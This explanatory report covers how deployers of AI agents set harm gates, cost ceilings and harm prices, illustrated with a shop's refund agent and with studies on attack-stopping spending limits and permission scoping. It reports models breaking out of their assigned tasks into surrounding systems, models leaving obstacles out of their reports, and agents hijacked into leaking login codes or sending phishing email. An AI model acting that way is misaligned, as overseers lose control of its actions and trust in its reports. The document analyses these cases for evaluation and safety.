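| Spending | $0.10 per session |

Zhang and colleagues replayed 41 recorded attacks under strict, moderate and relaxed settings, and the limits stopped the attack in all 123 cases. The growth limit mattered most, because without it attackers in five of the six attack types spent 4 to 15 times as much before another limit stopped them. It triggered in only 2 of 1,050 harmless runs.

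The fixed limit on tool use interrupted all 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps at the sixth turn, and would do the same to the 30-turn episode from the section on cost. When Zhang and colleagues made the limit depend on whether the prompt was also growing quickly, it interrupted none of the 60, and the four limits together still stopped all 41 attacks. The spending limit still interrupted 7 of the 60 workflows.

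They therefore tried a spending limit that rises with progress. It starts at $0.10 and rises to $0.13 and then $0.16 when the host confirms that the agent has reached a milestone. On 24 legitimate workflows with one model and the other three limits switched off, the agent completed 22 under this policy and 13 under a fixed $0.10 limit. The mean cost per workflow rose from $0.099 to $0.113, but the cost per success fell from about $0.18 to $0.12.

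That comparison does not show that the milestones helped, because Zhang and colleagues did not test a flat limit of $0.16, which would have allowed every workflow at least as much money. The case for milestones is that an attacker's loop makes no real progress and so would stay limited to $0.10, whereas a flat $0.16 limit would let it spend $0.06 more. The host has to confirm each milestone itself, because a model or tool could falsely report success. For the shop's agent, the host could check for the order in the database or the refund in the payment system.

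The host can also resend less. On two providers, keeping every old tool result in full cost 21 to 30% more than replacing old results with short factual summaries. On tasks that needed the earlier information, agents with summaries succeeded 10 and 11 times out of 12. When the host deleted the old results, the agents succeeded twice.

Zhang and colleagues put the parties who may change the limits in order of authority. The model provider can cap the whole account, the company running the agent divides its budget among applications, developers define what counts as progress, and users can set a lower limit for their own task. Each party may lower a limit set above it but not raise it, so the tightest limit applies. A customer who tells the shop's agent to take as long as it needs therefore gets no extra budget. The thresholds in the table suit those experiments, and Zhang and colleagues advise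 deployers to set their own. They withheld their code and data to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot yet check the results.

### Three kinds of gate

An absolute gate is a fixed limit on the rate of harmful episodes, such as the shop's 1%. An agent that exceeds the limit is rejected however much money it saves, whereas a price on harm lets savings offset the harm. The simplest way to judge whether the limit is sensible is to multiply it by the expected traffic. With 100,000 episodes a year, a 1% limit allows 1,000 harmful episodes, so it is too high if the manager would not accept that many.

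A relative gate requires a new configuration to be no worse than the present system. Suppose the shop already uses A, which does harm in 0.6% of episodes. D, at 0.7%, passes the absolute gate but fails the relative one. If the shop instead uses C, at 2.4%, a relative gate would accept a configuration that does harm in 2% of episodes. Relative gates suit a deployer who cannot justify a specific limit on harm but knows that people tolerate the present system, which may be a team of human staff.

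Relative gates can also drift. Two test results seldom match exactly, so the deployer has to allow a small margin. If the margin is 0.1 percentage points and each replacement uses all of it, ten replacements could each pass and together take the shop from 0.6% to 1.6%. The shop can prevent this by comparing every replacement with the original system, or by also keeping an absolute limit.

Abbas and colleagues recommend setting a separate limit for each class of harm, based on its severity. The shop could allow mistaken refunds in 1% of episodes and disclosures in 0.1%, though that would still permit up to 100 disclosures a year. E made mistaken refunds in 3 of 1,000 episodes, well within the limit. It made a disclosure in 1 of 1,000, exactly at the limit, so one more by chance would have made it fail. Stricter limits on rarer harms are usually right, but the shop needs much more evidence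 to enforce them.

### Why testing cannot demonstrate zero

The natural limit for the worst harms is zero, but no test can show that a configuration meets it. By the formula for repeated attacks, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent episodes is *(1 − p)ⁿ*, where *p* is now the true rate of harm. An agent that discloses data in 0.1% of episodes therefore has a 37% chance of completing a 1,000-episode test without a disclosure, and if deployed it would expose about 100 customers in its first year. Statisticians conventionally set the upper bound at the true rate that would give a clean result a 5% chance of occurring. This bound is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, so 1,000 clean episodes rule out rates above about 0.3%. Zhang and colleagues' growth limit caused no false alarms in one set of 210 harmless runs, so its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.4%. A larger test lowers the upper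 bound but never to zero, and the bound applies only to the kinds of request the test contained.

A deployer can come closer to zero by removing the means of doing the harm. If the order tool returns only the logged-in customer's orders, the agent cannot use it to look up anyone else's address, whatever the model writes. Engineers can check this restriction by inspecting the tool's code and permissions. The guarantee covers only this route, and it fails if the code or the login check has a fault. A limit of zero also makes sense after deployment. For example, the deployer could switch the agent off after a single confirmed disclosure and keep it off until someone has found the cause.

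### A standard fixed before the experiment

A gate is most useful when the deployer sets it before seeing any results. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) gives an example. It describes a system that reads a task description and grants the agent only the permissions, out of 15, that the task seems to need. One version used RoBERTa-large, a small trained model, to choose the permissions, and another used Claude Haiku 4.5. Noyan tested both on 100 tasks from a fictional company.

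Before the experiments, Noyan committed to two requirements. The system had to deny a necessary permission in fewer than 10% of tasks, and its precision had to be at least 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the task needed, averaged over the 15 types. The first requirement prevents the system from passing by refusing everything, and the second prevents it from passing by granting everything.

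Each version assigns every permission a confidence score and grants those above a threshold. Noyan tried six settings. Two used the same threshold for all permissions, and four used higher thresholds for riskier ones.

| Threshold for high-, medium- and low-risk permissions | RoBERTa: precision | RoBERTa: tasks denied a needed permission | Haiku: precision | Haiku: tasks denied a needed permission |
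|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for all | 0.898 | 22% | 0.848 | 11% |
| 0.8 for all | 0.941 | 27% | 0.895 | 22% |
| 0.7 / 0.5 / 0.3 | 0.897 | 21% | 0.842 | 11% |
| 0.6 / 0.4 / 0.2 | 0.885 | 18% | 0.816 | 11% |
| 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.832 | 16% | 0.697 | 10% |
| 0.8 / 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.915 | 21% | 0.865 | 14% |

None of the six settings met the standard with either model. RoBERTa reached the required precision in two settings, but in every setting it denied a needed permission in at least 16% of tasks. Haiku came closest to meeting the requirement on denials, at exactly 10%, but its precision was far too low.

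Noyan reported the failure and still recommended the last setting as the best balance. This shows why the standard should be set before the results are seen. If Noyan had chosen it afterwards, a 25% limit on denials might have seemed reasonable, and the recommended setting would have passed. With only 100 test tasks, Haiku's true rate could easily be 8% rather than the measured 10 or 11%, so we can't tell from the table whether the near misses really failed. RoBERTa's 21% is further from the limit.

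Noyan also learned from the failure what to fix. A third of RoBERTa's remaining severity-weighted risk came from the permission to read the database, which covers both harmless and sensitive data. Splitting that permission could separate the two, which no threshold can do. In a trial calculation, replacing the model's judgement on external email with a fixed list of approved recipients raised precision to 0.940 and cut denials to 18%. That result still fails, but it improved both measures at once, which no change of threshold did.

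The same experiment measured how often absolute prohibitions block legitimate tasks. Noyan wrote three rules that banned risky pairs of permissions, such as reading an uploaded file and sending data to the web. The rules blocked 6 to 31% of legitimate tasks in three departments when they were applied to every permission a department might need, without the model narrowing the list first. In 56 of the 57 blocked tasks, the agent didn't need both permissions. Noyan suggests blocking the second permission only when the agent tries to use it, but has not tested this.

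### Who sets the limits

The law mostly leaves the numbers to the organisation. Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce each risk, and the system's overall risk, until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. The provider must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand, as Noyan did, but the Act doesn't set those thresholds. A shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk under the Act. The US AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in 2023, is voluntary and expressly does not prescribe how much risk to tolerate. Organisations decide that within applicable laws and industry norms.

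The shop's management therefore has to choose the 1% and be able to defend it. The team that built the agent has an interest in a loose gate, so someone accountable for the harm should set it. Whoever owns the budget can set the cost ceiling. The rule that the tightest limit wins also applies to gates, so the support team may adopt a stricter limit than management's, but not a looser one.

### How developers applied gates in 2026

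The most visible safety gates of 2026 were OpenAI's decisions about which models to release, beginning with GPT-6 Astra. In August, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

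This threshold measures what a model can do, while the shop's gate measures how often an agent does harm. Crossing it still allowed a release, but OpenAI had to show that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", a judgement not tied to any published number. In OpenAI's published tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of runs to break into surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task, while Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this test ran without its cyber safeguards and does not describe normal use.

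OpenAI then released the model but at first limited its advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It planned to give defenders wider access later. OpenAI expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

Developers disagreed about when to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, days before OpenAI announced a pause in August, Anthropic insisted its own safety measures were solid enough that it could carry on.

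The second decision was OpenAI's, in late September, to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and reporting its work to the user. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two unnamed safety evaluations. A deployer who compared only success rates would have preferred the new model. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was less prone to stop before finishing a task, and that Jain described the balance between persistence and staying in scope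 as difficult.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. It costs developers 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), and succeeded in 53.5% of attempts at a hacking test, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tightened its default refusals in response and acknowledged that the model is less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

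GPT-6.2 Astra also got worse in some respects. Infobae, citing OpenAI's safety documentation, reports that it more often leaves out obstacles when describing its work, and that in early tests it resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI adjusted the refusal limits and said it was investigating the omissions. A strict rule of "no worse than the present system on any measure" would have blocked this release too, at least over the omissions. OpenAI has not published its thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell why it released the model anyway. It may have judged the decline smaller than GPT-6.1's, or weighed it against other gains.

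These were all decisions about releasing a model to the public, and OpenAI didn't test the shop's refund tool, prompts or customers, so the shop can't use them to determine which configuration passes its own gate. But the shop, like OpenAI, needs to test each new version against the one it replaces, even when the new version is cheaper and finishes more tasks. A shop moving from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra for the lower price should check in particular whether the agent's reports still match the log of tool calls.

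The shop can also release a configuration partially. If it fails only on refunds, the shop can let it answer tracking questions and keep refunds with its staff. The gate can also depend on who bears the risk. Jain told CNBC that OpenAI has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. The shop could likewise accept a higher rate of wrong refund decisions during a trial in which a person approves every payment, provided it tests the agent again before removing the approval step.

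## Rules for combining cost and safety into one choice

The shop's gate and ceiling narrow the choice to D and E, but a deployer can also decide by discarding dominated configurations, adding the measures into a composite score, or putting a price on each harmful episode. These rules lead to different choices from the same table, so the shop should settle on one before it looks at the results.

### Dominance

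Dominance is the least controversial of these rules, because it needs no judgement about what a harmful episode is worth.

CAISI's 2025 comparison of DeepSeek and US models seems to offer a clear case of dominance, in which one model is cheaper than another, equally capable and much harder to hijack. According to NIST, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four US models (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4). GPT-5 mini cost 35% less than the best DeepSeek model at similar performance. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than "evaluated U.S. frontier models" to obey an attacker's instructions.

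However, the two findings compare different models. The cost figure compares V3.1 with GPT-5 mini, while the hijacking figure compares R1-0528 with a group of US models that NIST's summary does not list. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for US models as a group. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts and the leading US model in none. It adds that CAISI used a smaller US model for the cost comparison to match V3.1's performance. None of these accounts includes a hijacking result for GPT-5 mini. It may well resist hijacking better than V3.1, but a deployer would have to test it to find out.

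The same gap appeared in 2026, when the cost advantage had moved to DeepSeek. NIST found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on most benchmarks but published no hijacking results with that comparison. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) included hijacking tests. Its security and safeguard tests covered the open-weight Chinese models GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, along with GPT-5.5 and three versions of Claude Opus. They did not cover GPT-5.4 mini, and the assessment has no cost comparison. The two 2026 reports therefore cannot establish whether either V4 Pro or GPT-5.4 mini dominates the other.

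GLM-5.2's ranking also depended on the attack. CAISI first used the most effective of 31 public attacks for each combination of model, harmful task and hiding place. None of the 31 hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to develop new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed US models. This second test covered only one harmful task and one hiding place, so it is weak evidence for a general ranking. It also compared US models running with their developers' filters to open-weight models running without any.

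CAISI's later reports mostly address how well a model can attack other systems, while the shop needs to know how easily others can attack its agent. A model could do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. In July 2026, CAISI and AISI published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities, which found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. NIST has since described GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

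The source of a comparison matters too. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cautions that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and cites an independent index on which the gap between US and Chinese models has stayed fairly constant. A team with both models on its shortlist can test them on its own traffic instead of relying on either source.

Even with complete data, dominance may eliminate few configurations. All five of the shop's configurations are on the frontier, so the rule eliminates none of them. Adding measures generally leaves more candidates. If a deployer compared 144 configurations on unrelated measures, on average about 6 would be on the frontier with two measures, 16 with three, 33 with four and 55 with five. Real measures are usually related, so the actual numbers will differ.

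Dominance also ignores the size of differences. Suppose a new configuration cost $0.06, succeeded in 95% of episodes and did harm in 1 of 1,000. Almost everyone would prefer it to C, but it would not dominate C, because C costs a cent less.

### Composite scores

A composite score always produces a full ranking. Mehta (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposes one for business agents called CLEAR, after its five dimensions of cost, latency, efficacy, assurance and reliability:

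*score = w_C × cost + w_L × latency + w_E × efficacy + w_A × assurance + w_R × reliability.*

The weights add up to 1 and default to 0.2 each. Deployers can change them, and Mehta suggests 0.4 for reliability and 0.3 for assurance in financial services. Efficacy is mainly the task success rate. Reliability is the chance of succeeding several times in a row, and assurance covers safety, security and compliance. The main measure of assurance is policy adherence,

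*1 − policy violations ÷ policy-critical actions.*

Configuration E, with 3 bad refunds out of 150, would score 0.98. Cost and latency are not percentages, so the formula rescales them, giving 1 to the best agent in the comparison and 0 to the worst.

Mehta tested six agent designs on 300 business tasks. The last column of the table shows the formula's result when the other five columns are weighted equally.

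| Agent | Success | Cost per task | Latency | Policy adherence | Eight successes in a row | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-Tuned | 70.3% | $0.27 | 3.8 | 0.93 | 72.8% | 0.87 |
| ReAct-GPT-o3 | 68.7% | $0.31 | 4.2 | 0.85 | 52.1% | 0.80 |
| Plan-Execute | 71.9% | $1.24 | 6.8 | 0.88 | 64.5% | 0.74 |
| ToolFormer | 69.5% | $1.89 | 5.9 | 0.82 | 55.7% | 0.70 |
| ReAct-GPT4 | 72.3% | $2.87 | 8.4 | 0.89 | 58.3% | 0.63 |
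| Reflexion | 74.1% | $5.12 | 12.7 | 0.91 | 61.2% | 0.45 |

The Pareto frontier in Mehta's table consists of Domain-Tuned, Plan-Execute, ReAct-GPT4 and Reflexion. Mehta instead marks ReAct-GPT-o3, Plan-Execute and Domain-Tuned, but Domain-Tuned beats both ReAct-GPT-o3 and ToolFormer in every column. Mehta also describes Reflexion as dominated by Plan-Execute, although Reflexion has a higher success rate and better policy adherence.

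In practice, Domain-Tuned may be better than all the others. Reflexion's lead in success is about 11 of the 300 tasks, which could be chance, and Domain-Tuned is ahead on every other measure. Domain-Tuned's cost may be understated, though, because Mehta's definition of cost lists tokens, inference and infrastructure but doesn't mention the one-off expense of tuning the model.

The composite score correctly ranks Domain-Tuned first. With positive weights, a dominated agent can never outrank the agent that dominates it, but it can outrank others. ReAct-GPT-o3 ranks second even though it is dominated and no deployer with this table should choose it. A policy-adherence gate of 0.90 would admit only Domain-Tuned and Reflexion, which the composite score ranks last. ReAct-GPT-o3 would fail the gate because it breaks policy in 15% of its policy-critical actions.

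This happens because a composite lets strength on one measure make up for weakness on another, at an exchange rate nobody chose. Costs in the table range from $0.27 to $5.12, so with equal weights, saving $4.85 per task adds as much to the score as raising policy adherence from 0 to 1. If each task has one policy-critical action, preventing a violation counts the same as saving $4.85, whether the violation is a late email or a leaked medical file.

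That exchange rate also depends on which agents are compared. Suppose someone added an agent that cost $20 per task and took 60 seconds. The range of costs would grow to $19.73, and so would the implied price of a violation. Plan-Execute would then score 0.83 and overtake ReAct-GPT-o3 at 0.81, although neither agent had changed.

Rescaling matters even more when harm is rare. Suppose the shop gives equal weight to cost (rescaled as in CLEAR), task success, and the share of harmless episodes. C wins with 0.92, ahead of D (0.89) and E (0.86), because the share of harmless episodes barely varies, from 97.6% for C to 99.8% for B. If the shop also rescales that share so that B gets 1 and C gets 0, E wins with 0.83, D follows with 0.82, and C comes last with 0.59. The weights are the same in both calculations, so C, the most harmful configuration, drops from first place to last only because of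 a technical choice that few managers would see.

The main evidence for CLEAR is a study of 15 people who lead AI deployments in companies. Each rated the results of 40 tasks for readiness to deploy, on a five-point scale. The ratings correlated at 0.41 with success alone, 0.58 with success and cost, and 0.83 with all five dimensions. Mehta presents this as better prediction of "production success", but the study measured expert opinion, and nobody put the agents into production. It is also unclear what the data points were, because a correlation of 0.41 would not reach the reported significance with only 15 experts or six agents. The study is still reasonable evidence that experienced deployers care about more than success and cost. They valued reliability most, then policy compliance and cost, which is a reason not to weight the dimensions equally.

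The reliability figures also look inconsistent. Domain-Tuned is reported to succeed eight times in a row more often (72.8%) than it succeeds once (70.3%), which is impossible on the same tasks. Mehta measured reliability on a sample of 60 tasks, which may have been easier for this agent. Whatever the explanation, the table is more useful for showing how composites work than for deciding which agent design to buy.

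A composite score suits measures the deployer is willing to trade against each other, such as cost and a second or two of delay. It also suits automated searches, which need a single number to maximise. If the composite includes harm, the deployer should at least work out the exchange rate the weights imply and ask whether anyone would defend it.

### Putting a price on harm

The alternative is to choose the exchange rate openly. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, score each request in dollars:

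*reward = −(cost + price of latency × seconds + price of error × error + price of abstention × abstention).*

*Error* is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 otherwise, and *abstention* is 1 if the system declines to answer and 0 otherwise. The price of error is what the deployer would pay to avoid one error. The best configuration is the one with the highest average reward. Unlike the weights in a composite, these prices have units, so people can argue about them using evidence, and adding another competitor doesn't change them.

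Using this method, Zellinger and Thomson found that reasoning models were the better choice on difficult mathematics problems once an error cost more than $0.01, if delay cost nothing. When a minute of delay cost $10, an error had to cost at least $10 for them to be the better choice. Even when an error cost only $0.10, a large model used alone usually beat a cascade, in which a small model answers first and passes questions on when its confidence is low. One cascade still beat the large model at error costs up to $10,000. Zellinger and Thomson conclude that deployers should typically use the most powerful model available, because errors cost far more than tokens.

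This advice is sensible when errors are just wrong answers and stronger models make fewer of them. It doesn't apply directly to agents, whose harmful actions depend on their tools, permissions and guards as well as their ability. In the shop's table, the large model with no guard has the highest success rate but does harm more often than B or E.

To apply the method, the shop needs two prices. Suppose a success is worth $1 and each harmful episode causes a loss of *L*. The net value of an episode is then the success rate in dollars, minus the cost, minus *L* times the harmful rate:

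| Configuration | Net value per episode |
|---|---|
| A | $0.60 − 0.006 *L* |
| B | $0.54 − 0.002 *L* |
| C | $0.73 − 0.024 *L* |
| D | $0.69 − 0.007 *L* |
| E | $0.72 − 0.004 *L* |

C is best if *L* is below $0.50, E is best from $0.50 to $90, and B is best above $90. Above $270, even B loses money, so the shop should not deploy any of the five.

The range for E is wide, so the shop doesn't need a precise estimate. If a typical harmful episode costs between $10 and $50, the answer is E. Zellinger and Thomson recommend making a table of the best choice at various prices for exactly this reason. The shop should also vary the value of a success:

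| Value of a success | Best choice as the loss per harmful episode rises |
|---|---|
| $0.30 | C up to $1.53, D up to $11, E up to $31, then none |
| $1 | C up to $0.50, E up to $90, B up to $270, then none |
| $3 | E up to $60, B up to $1,150, then none |
| $5 | A up to $35, B up to $2,030, then none |

Each of the five configurations is the right choice at some pair of prices. Using the method to choose one therefore requires estimates of both prices, though rough estimates are often enough.

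The price of an error can be difficult to estimate. For example, Zellinger and Thomson calculate the price of a wrong medical diagnosis from malpractice claims. They assume that the average payout is $500,000, that a doctor faces one claim per 100,000 diagnoses, that two thirds of claims involve a real error, and that 1 diagnosis in 100 is wrong. The chance that an error leads to a claim is then 2/3 × 0.00001 ÷ 0.01, or about 1 in 1,500, which makes the price of an error $333. Elsewhere in the same passage, they put it at about $1,000. This threefold discrepancy would matter only to a deployer whose best choice changes between the two prices.

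A more serious problem is that a price based on the deployer's own losses undervalues harm to people who are unlikely to notice, complain or sue. The calculation counts only what the hospital pays out for an error, so it omits harm to patients who never sue. Similarly, the shop might lose nothing if a customer never learns that the agent gave their address to a stranger. The shop could use a higher price that reflects the customer's loss, but it would have to choose that price without a market or court record as a guide.

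Pricing also works badly for harms that are rare and severe, because the choice can depend on one chance event and a guess at its price. One of E's four harmful episodes was a disclosure. If the shop prices a disclosure at $5,000, that single event lowers the average value of an episode by $5, about seven times the $0.72 that E earns before any harm. If the disclosure had by chance not occurred in the test, E would have looked excellent.

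### Gate first, then optimise

Abbas and colleagues combine pricing with limits. They would put a price on mistaken refunds and a limit on disclosures of sensitive data. People may agree on which severe harms are worse without agreeing on a price for each, and adding a severity score to a sum of money would give a number without a meaningful unit. Severe harms are therefore left out of the objective.

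The objective, called risk-adjusted deployment efficiency or RADE, is a net value:

*RADE = utility − λ × (inference + retries + human review + expected priced harm).*

Expected priced harm is the probability of each priced failure times the damage it does. The factor *λ* converts money into units of utility, and equals 1 if utility is already in dollars. The deployer maximises this value subject to several constraints:

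- Each critical class of harm stays below its own limit.
- The average response time stays below a maximum.
- The exposure of private data, for example to an outside provider, stays within the permitted boundary.
- The computing resources the system needs stay within the budget.

Abbas and colleagues describe a severe harm as "a budget to respect, not a cost to trade". A deployer can also give a harm both a price and a limit.

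If a mistaken refund costs the shop $40, E's three mistakes per 1,000 episodes cost $0.12 per episode. If a success is worth $1, E's net value per episode is $0.85 − $0.13 − $0.12 = $0.60. The disclosure counts only towards the disclosure limit, so it does not affect this number.

Based on point estimates, D and E pass the shop's simpler gate, which covers both harms together. D is the cheapest and E the most useful, so the shop still has to choose what to optimise. If it minimises the agent's own cost, it gets D. If it maximises net value at $1 per success, it gets E, whatever the price of harm. D would have the higher net value only if a success were worth less than about $0.67 and nobody had to deal with the failures, but the shop's staff deal with them at $3 each. Under RADE, a request that a person completes counts as a success, and the person's time counts as a human review cost. The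 total cost per request, from the section on cost, is then $0.58 for E and $0.79 for D, so E is better by $0.21 per request before any price is put on harm.

### Why not divide success by cost

One possible rule is to choose the configuration with the most success per dollar. CLEAR includes such a ratio, cost-normalised accuracy, which is accuracy divided by cost. Abbas and colleagues give two arguments against choosing by ratios.

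The ratio of completion rate to cost favours systems that do very little at very low cost. Suppose one system completes 20% of requests at $0.01 per request and another completes 90% at $0.10 per request, with each success worth $1. The ratio is 20 for the first and 9 for the second, but the net value per request is $0.19 for the first and $0.80 for the second, and almost any operator would prefer the second. Cost per success also favours the first system, at $0.05 compared with about $0.11. It is useful only alongside the completion rate, or for comparing systems that already complete enough requests.

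The other argument is that a ratio depends on what counts as zero utility. At $1 per success, D delivers $10.86 of success per dollar and E delivers $6.54, so D looks better. Suppose the shop already has a web form that resolves 70% of requests, and it counts only what the agent adds to that. D now adds 6 percentage points for $0.07, or $0.86 per dollar, while E adds 15 for $0.13, or $1.15 per dollar, so E looks better. E's net value is $0.03 higher than D's under both ways of counting.

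Applying a gate first does not fix the problem with choosing by a ratio. Among the configurations that pass the shop's gate and ceiling, choosing by success per dollar would still favor D, which leaves the most work for the support desk.

### Does a gate really avoid putting a price on harm?

An economist could object that a gate still puts a price on harm without stating it. Zellinger and Thomson prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, every set of prices corresponds to a set of limits and vice versa. At $1 per success, moving from E to B would reduce the shop's net value by $0.18 per episode and avoid 2 harmful episodes in 1,000. By choosing E, the shop declines to pay $90 to avoid one harmful episode, even if its managers insist that harm has no price.

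The equivalence holds only while everything else stays the same. Suppose the shop prices a harmful episode at $2, which makes E the best choice, and the small model's provider then cuts its prices so that C costs $0.01 per episode instead of $0.05. C's net value rises to $0.77 − 0.024 × $2 = $0.722, while E's stays at $0.712, if we ignore the effect on the part of E's traffic that uses the small model. The pricing rule now selects C, which raises harmful episodes from 4 to 24 per 1,000, while the gate still rejects it. Whether the gate's rejection is better depends on the harm. A shop that loses only a few dollars of its own money may reasonably accept more mistakes in return for larger savings, but cheaper tokens don't justify leaking more customers' addresses.

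Another objection is that a gate set at 1% passes a configuration that does harm in 0.99% of episodes and rejects one that does harm in 1.01%, though the two are almost equally safe. Suppose F does harm in 1.01% of episodes and costs $0.05 per episode, while G does harm in 0.99% and costs $0.15, with the same success rate. Over 100,000 episodes, the gate makes the shop spend $10,000 more to avoid 20 harmful episodes, or $500 for each. If the shop then picks the cheapest configuration that passes, it would not pay even one dollar more for a configuration that did harm in 0.1% of episodes, which would avoid another 890 harmful episodes.

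The reply to the first half is that the limit can be useful without marking a moral difference. Like Noyan's requirements, it is meant to commit the deployer in advance. A deployer who may waive the limit for a near miss at 1.01% can use the same argument at 1.03%, and whoever wants the savings will usually press them to do so. A test of ordinary size couldn't distinguish the two rates anyway, because at a true rate of 1%, the number of harmful episodes in 1,000 typically varies by about three in either direction. In practice, the limit leads deployers to look for configurations well below it. If a limit is badly chosen, the deployer can change it for all candidates and test again.

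The second half of the objection is correct and is a good reason not to use a gate alone. Further reductions in harm should still count in a configuration's favor after it passes. For harms like mistaken refunds, the deployer can credit these reductions by putting a price on each remaining harmful episode. For harms without a price, the deployer can at least choose the safer of two configurations whose net values are close.

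### When limits interfere with each other

The binding constraint differs from one deployment to another. Abbas and colleagues describe five kinds of deployment. For a research assistant, cost matters more, and moderate failure is tolerable because users can often check the answers. An offline assistant in a hospital may have excellent privacy and still be dangerous because its medical information is out of date. In customer support, the main risks are unauthorised actions and too much work for human reviewers, so Abbas and colleagues suggest letting the agent write about a refund but requiring a separate check before it pays one.

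They also point out that a tight resource budget can weaken safety. Under heavy demand, a system close to its limit may shorten the context, retrieve less evidence or turn off a verifier. Suppose the shop's guard model is skipped whenever the service is overloaded. On the busiest day of the year, configuration E would run partly without its guard, and the harmful rate measured in the test would no longer apply. The shop should therefore decide in advance how to handle heavy load. Making customers wait or passing them to staff is safer than skipping the check.

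### What an average can hide

A gate on the average rate of harm has a loophole. Suppose the shop sends 70% of its traffic to E and 30% to C. The average cost falls from $0.13 to

*0.7 × $0.13 + 0.3 × $0.05 = $0.106,*

and the harmful rate becomes

*0.7 × 0.4% + 0.3 × 2.4% = 1.0%.*

The mixture meets the gate exactly, even though C alone fails it by a wide margin. Customers whose requests go to C face a 2.4% risk, six times the risk for everyone else.

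RADE's formal constraint would allow this because it limits the probability of harm per request for the whole system, and the mixture counts as one system. The Safety Game method, which randomises between responses to keep the average risk under a cap, has the same property. In general, a rule that minimises cost under an average limit will add the cheap, harmful option until it reaches the limit. Here, that would use up the margin between E's 0.4% and the gate's 1%. Over 100,000 episodes, the shop would save $2,400 and cause 600 more harmful episodes, a saving of $4 for each one. The mixture would also succeed in only 82.9% of episodes instead of 85%, and the extra failures would cost $6,300 in staff time, which is more than the shop saved.

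How unfair the mixture is depends on who gets C. If the harness picks at random for every request, each customer faces the same 1% risk in advance, and frequent customers will get both configurations over time. If the shop assigns C to customers without a paid membership, or to those who write in a language that costs more to handle with the large model, the same people face a 2.4% risk every time and may never share in the savings. Even random assignment is hard to defend to a customer who is harmed, because the shop had a much safer configuration running and chose not to use it for that request.

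The simplest remedy is to require every configuration in a mixture to pass the gate by itself. Sending 60% of traffic to E and 40% to D also costs $0.106, and it succeeds in 81.4% of episodes, 1.5 percentage points less than the mixture with C. But it causes harm in only 0.52% of episodes, and no customer faces a risk above 0.7%.

The shop cannot apply a 1% gate to every type of request, because all five configurations would fail. Even B did harm 5% of the time on the 20 risky requests in the earlier example, such as a change of address just before a refund. The shop can instead set limits for the groups of customers who would bear the harm, such as members and non-members or speakers of each supported language, and handle the riskiest requests separately. For example, it could send every address change before a refund to a person, because no configuration in the table is safe enough to handle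 these requests alone.

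## Finding good candidates without testing every configuration

The shop compared five configurations, but its settings allow thousands. There are 144 combinations of model, reasoning effort, prompt, permissions and guard model, as described in the first section. Adding three sets of tool descriptions, four step limits and three ways of routing requests would raise the total to 5,184. Testing each on 1,000 episodes would cost about $920,000 at the average price of the five configurations in the table, and somebody would then have to judge over five million logs.

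To spend less on testing, the shop can test each configuration on fewer tasks or test fewer configurations. Both work fairly well for cost and task success, but much less well for rare harm.

### What a test run costs

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, compiled the cost of agent tests from HAL's records. The median run on 50 software-repair tasks cost $163, or $3.26 per task, with a range of $0.08 to $32 per task depending on the model and harness. Fifty airline customer-service tasks cost $22. Running one agent on all seven HAL benchmarks with cost data cost about $800. HAL's figures don't account for caching and include some costs twice, so the real bills were lower. Even at half the price, testing 144 configurations on the seven benchmarks would cost about $58,000.

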